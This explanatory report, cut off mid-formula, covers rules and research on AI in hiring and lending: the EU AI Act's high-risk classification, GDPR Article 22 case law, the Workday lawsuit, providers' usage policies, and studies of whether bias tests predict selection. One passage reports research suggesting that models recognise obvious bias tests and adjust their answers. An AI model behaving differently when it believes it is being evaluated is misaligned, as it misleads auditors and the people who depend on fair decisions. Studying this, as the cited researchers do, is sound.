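The Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions, as described in the provider's own documents. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and access to essential services. A system intended for a listed use is "high-risk", which means it is lawful but subject to the duties described below.

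The list covers systems for recruiting or selecting people for jobs, and systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state that a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and that it still counts if a credit agency produces it and a bank uses it.

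A system stays on the high-risk list even if a human reviewer is added, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, classes a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even when recruiters are free to overrule it. The page also includes software that decides which social media users see a job advertisement. The Act therefore covers a step that a decision audit misses, since the audit counts only people who apply.

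The list doesn't cover every similar use, though. The European Commission counts ordinary loans and mortgages as essential services but leaves out loans for travel or leisure and systems that only set the price of a loan. Fraud detection is also exempt. Grants to scholars and museums don't appear in any of the eight areas, so a European agency that repeated DOGE's review of humanities grants would probably owe none of these duties. The Commission can add uses to the list, but it would normally do so only after noticing a problem.

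### Merely preparatory tasks

A system can fall within a listed use and still escape the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, which reproduces the law, one of four conditions has to hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result.
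- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

None of these applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, finances or reliability. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

In its hiring examples, the Commission treats a program that looks for bias in past hiring decisions using anonymised records as exempt under the third condition. An employer can therefore use AI to audit its decisions without making the audit tool itself high-risk.

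The European Commission reads the fourth condition narrowly. Read broadly, it could exempt almost any model, since an employer can describe almost any model as preparation for a human decision. Under the Commission's reading, software that finds the relevant legal provisions for a benefits officer is preparatory because it doesn't evaluate the case, but software that makes a specific recommendation or evaluates the case is not, because it plays a decisive role. Vendors also can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among several small models, because the Commission treats them as one system if their joint output materially influences the decision.

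The payroll verdict, "Does not meet the requirements, do not advance", is plainly high-risk because it is a specific recommendation and the model had to evaluate the applicant to write it.

The loan summary is harder to classify because it makes no recommendation. Its provider could argue that it only rearranges information, like a program that extracts details from CVs and stores them in a searchable database, which the Commission would exempt. But the Commission would exempt software that sorts visa documents into folders only if it doesn't hide any documents or label them as more or less useful. Summarizing a file requires judging how useful each line is. The officer never learned about the permanent contract starting in June, much as if the software had hidden it. On that reading the summary is high-risk too, but a court might disagree, and the guidelines are still a draft.

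### Who owes which duties

The provider of a high-risk system has most of the duties. It must identify and reduce risks, check its training and test data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also tell deployers how accurate the system is and how to use it. For hiring and credit systems, the provider certifies its own compliance without an outside inspector.

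A deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them, so the payroll applicant would know that a model was involved. A lender also has to assess in advance how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. A private employer usually doesn't have to, which is odd given how much a job matters.

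Someone who has lost out can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation that mentioned two missed payments would be enough to show the loan applicant the mistake.

All this assumes that somebody sold the system for hiring or lending. General models such as ChatGPT have no such purpose, and many employers will paste CVs into them. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that makes a general system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes the provider of the new system and takes on all of a provider's duties. An employer that builds its own screening tool on a model from OpenAI or Google is in a similar position.

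The company that made the original system then stops being its provider for this purpose, but it still has duties to the new provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the company to give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. This is close to what McDermid and colleagues wanted from upstream developers.

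However, the original company owes none of this help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignored the warning would have a provider's full duties and little of the information needed to meet them. This should discourage employers from making such changes, but it also gives the maker of a general system a reason to forbid high-risk uses on paper while tolerating them in practice. A separate provision reduces this problem by requiring a written agreement about the information that companies will share when they supply models for use inside high-risk systems.

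Disclaimers work less well for a company that wants customers for the use it disclaims. Secure Privacy, which publishes compliance guidance, reads the draft guidelines as treating a provider's marketing as primary evidence of intended purpose. On that reading, a vendor that advertises faster shortlisting of job candidates can't rely on terms of service that exclude hiring.

### The timetable

None of the duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them. Under Article 113 of the Act, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

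The European Union says it delayed the rules mainly because many member states had not set up the authorities to supervise them and the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law, so without standards each provider has to work out for itself what counts as adequate testing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management.

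The effects of the postponement can last longer than sixteen months, because systems already on the market by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model of system, so a vendor that sells one copy of a screening tool in November 2027 can go on selling the same tool for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but those for private employers and lenders have no such deadline. How long the exemption lasts may depend on whether replacing the language model inside a product counts as a significant change. It probably should, since Llama 3 and Gemma treated the same care records so differently.

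One of the July amendments could help auditors sooner. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, which is partly why employers often can't calculate selection rates by group. The amended Act lets deployers as well as providers process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. It doesn't require deployers to check for bias, and they will still lack any data that applicants never gave.

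### When a score counts as the decision

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives human involvement far more weight. The GDPR is the EU's main privacy law and has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

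The word "solely" seems to make the rule easy to avoid. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee signs the refusal, the agency can claim that it decided nothing, and the bank can claim that a person decided.

The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

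The judges were worried about who could answer the applicant's questions. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The agency did know, but it wouldn't have had to explain the score to the applicant.

A prediction can legally become the decision if the deployer relies on it heavily enough. In the earlier example, the repayment score of 62 is one input among several if the lender weighs it against the applicant's savings and history. But if the lender refuses nearly everyone below its cut-off, whoever produced the score has made an automated decision under Article 22. The court didn't say how often a lender has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The case also didn't involve written summaries, which may influence an officer's decision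 just as strongly without containing a number.

A second ruling, in February 2025, strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough (C-203/22).

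The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. A separate bill that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would amend the article to confirm that a company may automate a decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Britain went further in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. The new rules allow most automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, as long as people can learn about them, contest them and ask for human intervention.

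### Suing the vendor

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has had laws against discrimination in hiring for decades. One lawsuit is testing whether those laws apply to companies that sell screening software.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications, in a federal court in California. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale's *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (2026) adds that the algorithm allegedly blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him.

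American employment law mostly regulates employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday was none of these to Mobley. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. In the revised complaint, Mobley argued, among other things, that Workday was the employers' agent. Federal law treats an employer's agent as an employer. The EEOC filed a brief arguing that the case should continue.

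In July 2024 Lin accepted the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, but rejected the argument that it was an employment agency. Employers have traditionally decided whom to reject and whom to interview. If they hand that job to Workday's software, Lin reasoned, Workday acts on their behalf, just as a human recruiter would. A company that sells a spreadsheet does not become an agent when an employer uses it to sort applicants by the employer's own criteria. Lin also relied on the timing of one rejection. Mobley received it at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying, which made it plausible that no person had read the application.

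The ruling let Mobley proceed with claims of disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group without a good enough business reason, regardless of intent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers using its software had rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

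In the latest ruling, in June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The suit's claims include disability discrimination and breaches of California employment law, Sunil (2026) reports in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*. Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws didn't apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found this "odd" because it seemed to imply that Workday was instead subject to the laws of all fifty states and of other countries.

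These rulings are about whether Mobley may sue, so they aren't evidence that the software discriminates, but the agency theory could change who is held responsible for a screening tool. A court can order a defendant to produce its records, and only the vendor's records may show whether its tool rejects the same people everywhere it is used.

### State rules and federal retreat

Mobley's case depends on a disparate-impact claim, a type the federal government has since stopped pursuing. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC, which had backed Mobley a year earlier, decided to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In November 2025 the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing disparate impact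 from its fair-lending rules.

An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so applicants can still sue on their own. But they first have to find out that software rejected them, and then find a lawyer. Disparate impact claims in lending are more vulnerable, because they rest largely on regulations and on how courts have interpreted the relevant statute.

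Colorado tried to fill the gap with a law that resembles the AI Act. As passed in 2024, it covered AI systems that are a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, whether intentional or not. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact, notify applicants, and let those they turned down correct wrong data and appeal. Industry objected, and the governor voiced misgivings publicly when he signed the bill. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a replacement, legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026. That December, Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

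California has relied more on regulations under existing laws. Its civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, confirm that the state's ban on employment discrimination applies to automated systems, and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Whether an employer tested for bias can count as evidence. A good audit may therefore help an employer in court, which gives employers a reason to audit that New York's law does not provide.

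California's privacy agency also adopted rules in September 2025 on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to give people notice, a way to find out how the system was used and, in many cases, a right to opt out. The rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. To stay outside them, a business needs a reviewer who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The loan officer who reads only the half-page summary would arguably fail that test, because the officer has no other information to consider.

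### What the providers forbid

Companies that sell access to general models set their own rules in usage policies that every customer accepts. These apply wherever the customer is, and a provider can enforce them by closing the account, without going to court. The table compares the versions that OpenAI issued in October 2025, Anthropic in September 2025 and Google in December 2024.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
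|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | High-stakes decisions in areas including employment, credit, housing, insurance and essential government services | Decisions about employment, credit, housing, insurance, health care and law, with CV screening named | Decisions that materially harm individual rights in areas including employment, finance, housing and social welfare |
| What the policy forbids | Automating them without human review | Using the model without the required safeguards | Automating them without human supervision |
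| Human role | Review | Review by a qualified professional before the decision is final | Supervision |
| Disclosure to the person affected | No specific rule in this clause | Customers or end users must know that AI is involved | No specific rule in this clause |

None of the three policies bans the use of AI in hiring or lending outright. All of them require human involvement, which makes them closer to Article 22 than to the AI Act. Anthropic's rules are the most demanding, but the company has clarified that they apply to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses. They may therefore not cover a recommendation that goes to a recruiter and that the applicant never sees, even though the policy names CV screening.

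The policies also fit awkwardly with the AI Act's opt-out from helping new providers. It is unclear whether a company that allows high-stakes uses with human review has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. To use the opt-out, it may have to adopt a stricter policy and lose a good deal of business.

A provider would struggle to detect a breach. It can recognise the use fairly easily, since an account that submits 4,000 CVs with the same instruction is almost certainly screening applicants. But it can't see whether a recruiter then reads the applications, because that happens in the employer's office. Some business customers also have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their prompts. Even where records exist, they might reveal little. In DOGE's review, Fox never overruled ChatGPT to keep a grant, but the logs wouldn't have shown that.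 They would have contained a long series of similar questions about grants.

Agents could make detection easier. If a model reads an application, rejects it and sends the email, with no message from a person in between, the provider's logs contain the whole breach. For other systems, a provider could ask large customers to show who reviews the outputs and how often the reviewers change them. A customer that has never overturned a recommendation would deserve a closer look, although the model's recommendations might be good.

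### Cost and vagueness

Critics of use-based rules complain most about the expense. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the provider of a typical high-risk system worth €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's value. A deployer might also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

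These figures predate the spread of general models, and they are based on a vendor with many customers. If 500 employers buy the same screening tool, the provider's costs come to less than €30 per employer. Article 25 can also make a small firm a provider if it asks a €20-a-month chatbot to sort forty CVs, and that firm has nobody to share the costs with. It will probably either stop using the chatbot or ignore the law. The EU now concedes that the burden has been heavier than it expected.

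Defenders answer that the small firm could instead buy a tool from a vendor that has already done the work, which would leave the firm with only a deployer's duties. The July amendments also let small and medium-sized companies use simplified documentation and quality controls. The payroll applicant loses the same job whatever the employer's size, so the price of the software is a poor guide to how much checking it needs.

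The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Whether a system "materially influences" a decision can determine whether its provider has full obligations under the Act or almost none, and the loan summary shows how uncertain the answer can be. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft came out more than three months late. The draft is also inconsistent in its hiring examples, which exempt the program that organises CVs as a "narrow procedural task" but cite the clause on preparatory tasks.

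A more precise rule would be easier to follow but also easier to avoid. If the law covered only scores and rankings, vendors could switch to paragraphs, which is roughly the weakness in New York's definition. Broad wording lets a regulator look at how the system affects the decision. Employers already work under open-ended standards in discrimination law, where a practice has to be "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". Courts have given those words a workable meaning over several decades, but that may not reassure a vendor that has to launch a product next year.

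Broad wording also leaves the provider to judge first whether an exception applies. It has to write down its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities if they ask. The July amendments removed the summary of the provider's grounds from the database entry. A researcher or a rejected applicant can look up which exception the provider of a hiring tool relies on, but only an authority can demand the provider's reasons.

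## Whether tests of a model predict who is selected

Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring system certifies it before any employer has used it. This certificate is most useful if bias in the model's predictions indicates how selection rates will differ between groups, because the provider could then test the model once and every employer could rely on the result. Otherwise, each employer has to run its own test with its own prompt, cut-off and applicants.

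Suppose a model gives three candidates from group A scores of 9, 5 and 1, and three from group B scores of 5, 5 and 5. Both groups average 5, so a comparison of averages shows no bias. But an employer with one place to fill will take the A candidate who scored 9, while an employer with five places will take everyone except the A candidate who scored 1. Which group does better depends on the number of places, and the provider doesn't know that number when it tests the model.

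### Average scores and selection

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, measured how often this happens. They gave two tasks to ten open models, all from 2024 or earlier. In the first, the models judged résumés for four jobs. GPT-3.5 had written six résumés per job, some strong and some weak, and the names on them signalled one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each model answered whether the candidate was a good fit, and the score was its probability of answering "yes". In the second task, the models gave grades from 1 to 5 to English essays by native speakers and by students from ten countries and territories in Asia.

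Cyberey and colleagues then simulated the selection. For the résumés, they drew pools of eight candidates, one from each group, and gave the available places to the highest scorers. They repeated this 1,800 times and calculated how far each group's selection rate differed from that of white men, both among all candidates and among qualified candidates only. For the essays, they compared each group with the native speakers.

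The table shows how closely four measures of bias followed those gaps. A correlation of 1 means the measure and the gap rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The two distance measures compare the whole spread of scores in two groups. Jensen–Shannon divergence reflects how little the spreads overlap, and earth mover's distance is how far one group's scores would have to shift to match the other's.

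| Measure of bias | Résumés: all candidates | Résumés: qualified only | Essays: all candidates | Essays: qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

On résumés, the difference in average score poorly predicted the gap in selection rates. Their correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of places rose from one to five. The difference in average score was a far better predictor on essays.

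The rank-biserial correlation did well on both tasks. To calculate it, one pairs every candidate from group A with every candidate from group B and looks at which of the two has the higher score:

RB = f − u

Here f is the share of pairs in which the A candidate scores higher, and u is the share in which the B candidate does. The result ranges from 1, when every A candidate outscores every B candidate, to −1, when the reverse is true.

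Suppose group A scores 9, 9, 9 and 1, and group B scores 7, 7, 7 and 7. Both groups average 7, but the A candidate scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs and lower in 4, so RB = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An employer with three places would give all of them to group A. The score of 1 lowers group A's average but doesn't affect its other members' chances, because selection depends on the order of the candidates and not on how far apart they are.

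The résumé scores had this kind of skew. Most were high, with a long tail of low scores and some extreme outliers, while the essay scores were more symmetrical. Cyberey and colleagues suggest this difference is why the average worked for essays but not for résumés. They didn't test the explanation separately, but the arithmetic makes it plausible.

Like an impact ratio calculated at the median, the rank-biserial correlation (RB) can miss a gap among the top candidates, because it gives a win at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top. In the opening example, group A's score of 9 wins three pairs, its 1 loses three and its 5 ties three, so RB is 0. Yet when there is only one place, it always goes to group A.

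A poor measure can also lead someone to choose the wrong model. When Cyberey and colleagues ranked the ten models by fairness, the usual measures often placed models with larger selection gaps above those with smaller ones. The usual measures also understated the disadvantage to white women. The ranking by rank-biserial correlation was close to the ranking by actual gaps.

This is a weaker case against testing models than it may seem, because the rank-biserial correlation uses only the model's scores. Those scores contain the information needed to predict a gap, and averaging them discards it. However, Cyberey and colleagues calculated both the correlation and the simulated selections from the same models, prompts and résumés. Their figures of 0.86 and 0.88 therefore can't show whether a provider's test would predict who an employer selects when it uses a different prompt or hires for a different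 job.

### The form of the question

An employer also has to choose a decision interface, the form in which it asks the model for a judgment. It might ask for a yes or no, a score, or a ranking of several candidates. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested how much this choice matters. (A second study in the same paper is about unauthorised attempts to influence the model.)

They started with 14 jobs in India, from backend engineer to orthopaedic surgeon. Using Castleman and colleagues' method, they removed required qualifications from a baseline résumé or added preferred ones, which gave 15 versions for each job, or 210 résumés in total. Four open-weight models judged every résumé 20 times. Fifteen people with experience in the relevant fields compared some of the versions and agreed with the intended order about 80% of the time, so a few of the models' apparent mistakes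 may be defensible.

The table shows the share of the 14 jobs in which a model's average judgment fell after the résumé lost required qualifications. Each cell gives the share for one lost qualification, then for three.

| Model | Yes or no (%) | Grade from 1 to 5 (%) | Score from 0 to 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 7 / 36 | 64 / 71 | 86 / 93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50 / 86 | 93 / 100 | 79 / 100 |
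| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 / 14 | 43 / 71 | 79 / 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 / 79 | 79 / 93 | 100 / 100 |

When a résumé lacked three required qualifications, Nemotron's scores fell for all 14 jobs, but its yes-or-no answers changed for only two. Part of this difference comes from how responses are counted, because a drop of half a point on the 100-point scale is enough, while a yes-or-no answer has to flip in at least some of the 20 runs. Still, a candidate who lacks three required qualifications should usually fail. For the backend engineer's job, removing three qualifications from the résumé lowered MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but MiniMax still shortlisted the candidate every time.

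Scores from different models also aren't directly comparable. Roy and colleagues found the cut-off at which each model's scores best matched its own yes-or-no answers. It was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron, and 73 for both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS. An employer that replaced MiniMax with DeepSeek and kept its old cut-off could get a very different shortlist, even if both models ranked the applicants identically.

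A rubric, in which the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, lets a recruiter check every entry, though it is not necessarily safer. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but their success at noticing missing ones ranged from 87% for DeepSeek to 26% for MiniMax.

When the models compared two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. The difference was 58% for Nemotron and 45% for DeepSeek, and both chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. Roy and colleagues conclude that the weaker candidate was then more likely to be chosen, although the models could also declare a tie. With four résumés, the strongest candidate had the best chance of being chosen when listed last. An applicant's prospects could therefore depend on the order in which the employer's software loads the files.

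Names had little effect. Roy and colleagues gave the résumés surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protection, and found no significant overall difference from other surnames. A parallel test with first names common among American ethnic groups produced 29 significant differences, all in Nemotron's scores. For the same surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Both scores would pass Nemotron's own cut-off of 56, but only the second would pass a stricter cut-off of 80.

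### Rating and ranking

Roy and colleagues changed the interface to test whether models recognise qualifications. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) made a similar change to test whether the direction of racial bias changes. Fourteen models judged requests for financial help with rent, medical bills or education. When they rated requests one at a time, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than White claimants on a five-point scale, with smaller advantages for Hispanic and Asian claimants. When they ranked requests side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 places behind White claimants, and Black claimants level with White claimants. These effects are small, but a provider that tested only ratings would have reported a bias in favour of Asian claimants, while the rankings show a bias against them.

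Lukk also had the models divide $10,000 among several claimants. Nearly all the models split the money equally when the requests differed only in the names. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121 when the requests also described different situations, which made the comparison less obvious. Lukk favours the explanation that the models recognise an obvious bias test and adjust their behaviour. If so, simple name-swap tests would understate bias.

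Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and had them rate applicants, accept or reject them, and rank them in groups of four. None of the 36 differences between groups was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The advantage in ratings was about half the size Lukk had found. In hiring, they collected enough rankings to rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found, but the results for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule it out.

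They also checked an assumption behind Lukk's explanation. Their models declared a tie whenever the applications were otherwise identical, even when the only difference was a hobby. Equal treatment in these tests is therefore not specific to race, and may simply be the correct answer to a question about identical people. When asked in a separate session what such a comparison was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, including when only the hobby differed. The two explanations are hard to separate because identical applications and an obvious test always occur together.

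The order of the list had the largest effect on the rankings. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, roughly twice the largest effect of race, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Roy and colleagues' models favoured the candidate listed last. No fixed adjustment for order would therefore suit every model, but an employer can ask several times, shuffling the candidates each time.

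Vohra and Ravikiran's results give some support to both sides. They warn that clearing a model under one interface does not clear it under another. But their five models showed no clear bias under any of the three interfaces, which is roughly what a provider would hope to show before certifying a model. However, the applications differed only in the names and came from twelve invented profiles in each field.

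### Simple tests and realistic tasks

Many standard bias tests resemble a real decision much less than these do. For example, a researcher might give a model the words "accountant is" and compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) called these "trick tests" and compared three of them with tasks that people use models for: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English. In both kinds of test, they measured how strongly the model linked occupations to a gender.

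They tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. Among the Llama models, the middle size was the least biased on all three trick tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, fewer than the three expected by chance. Results also varied between the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories was little use for predicting the result on language exercises. The models are now very old, and none of the tasks involved selecting anyone. But if results on one writing task don't reliably predict results on another, there is little reason to expect either to predict bias in hiring.

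*Bias after Prompting* (2025), by researchers at Apple, reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared a model's bias before and after they adapted it with a prompt. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender when models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion when they answered questions. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024) had also found a strong correlation for gender, whereas older studies of fine-tuned models, which developers train further for a particular task, had found none. The difference makes sense because further training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself.

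The two sets of findings are reasonably consistent. Bias seems to persist when the prompt changes but the task stays similar, and to become unpredictable when the task changes. Most employers use a model through a prompt, which makes the provider's test more likely to predict bias in their use, but the test may not have covered their task.

Even a longer prompt for the same task can change who is selected. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran simple hiring tests, in which an instruction not to discriminate brought bias close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With the same instruction, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates.

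The effect was hard to predict. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6% to 9% when the prompt included a description of Meta and the models answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

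### From one model to its successor

A certificate would also have to remain valid after updates to the model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same paired-résumé test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They based the test on Patrick Kline and colleagues' correspondence audit. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements and gave one candidate in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to call each candidate.

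GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, called White candidates 2.12 percentage points more often than Black candidates. Kline and colleagues had found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B), and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

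Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in GPT-4o-mini. It then fell to almost nothing in GPT-5.4-mini. Gao and colleagues think that training models to behave well first overcorrected the bias and later became more precise. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only one of the 14 models that dates from 2023, so it is the study's only evidence of the earlier bias in favour of White candidates.

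The net gap also leaves out most of the decisions that changed. Llama-3.1-8B treated the two candidates differently in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of only 3 points, but that doesn't help the applicants who were rejected. Some of the differences are probably due to general instability. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* found that search models that rank applicants can react about as strongly to changes unrelated to race or gender as they do to changes of race or gender.

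If an employer had audited GPT-3.5-turbo and given Black candidates a small bonus to correct for its bias, switching to GPT-4o-mini with the bonus still in place would have made matters worse. Any certificate must therefore name the exact model version and expire when the provider replaces that version.

### Models that prefer their own writing

The tests so far measure bias against a race or gender. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a large bias that such tests would miss. They took 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were widely used, and had several models write a new opening summary for each from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without seeing anything else.

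They define self-preference as the probability that the model picks its own summary minus the probability that it picks the other. After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, they found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. GPT-4o had the 82% figure, which means it chose its own summary in about 91 of every 100 pairs. People also compared a sample of the summaries, and the three models included in that comparison tended to choose their own summary even when people thought the human-written one was better.

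Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool had ten summaries, two for each of five candidates, and the model chose four. Summaries written by the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than human-written ones, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Some of this advantage may have come from clearer writing, which the simulation did not adjust for. A model that also read each candidate's work history might give less weight to the summary.

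The models were less consistent in judging one another's summaries. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When Xu and colleagues used human judgments of quality as the standard, none of these preferences between models was significant.

Telling the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61%, and Llama's from 79% to 30%. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced both to 30% or less. But models that small may be poor judges of a résumé, so the vote could be replacing some of the bias with random error.

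A provider can measure a model's self-preference in advance, but can't tell from that measurement which applicants will miss out on a job. If every applicant used the employer's model to write a summary, or if none did, nobody would gain an advantage. The harm is greatest when some applicants use it and others don't, and that mix varies between employers. Self-preference could also create a racial or age gap if one group uses the model more than another, even though the model ignores names.

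### What a test of the model can still establish

Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If a model favours one group across thousands of otherwise identical résumés, an employer has good reason to avoid it or investigate further, whatever interface the employer uses. A pass shows only how the model behaved under the conditions of the test.

Providers can also detect biases that most employers can't. Suppose an employer selects about half its applicants and one group's selection rate is 2.12 percentage points lower than another's, as in Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5-turbo. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the employer would need roughly 8,700 applicants from each group. A provider can generate as many pairs as it needs. A bias too small for any one employer to notice can still affect many people if thousands of employers use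 the model.

Some repairs are possible only inside the model. Karvonen and Marks found the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between, for example, Black and White candidates. They then moved the activity for every candidate to the midpoint between the two groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

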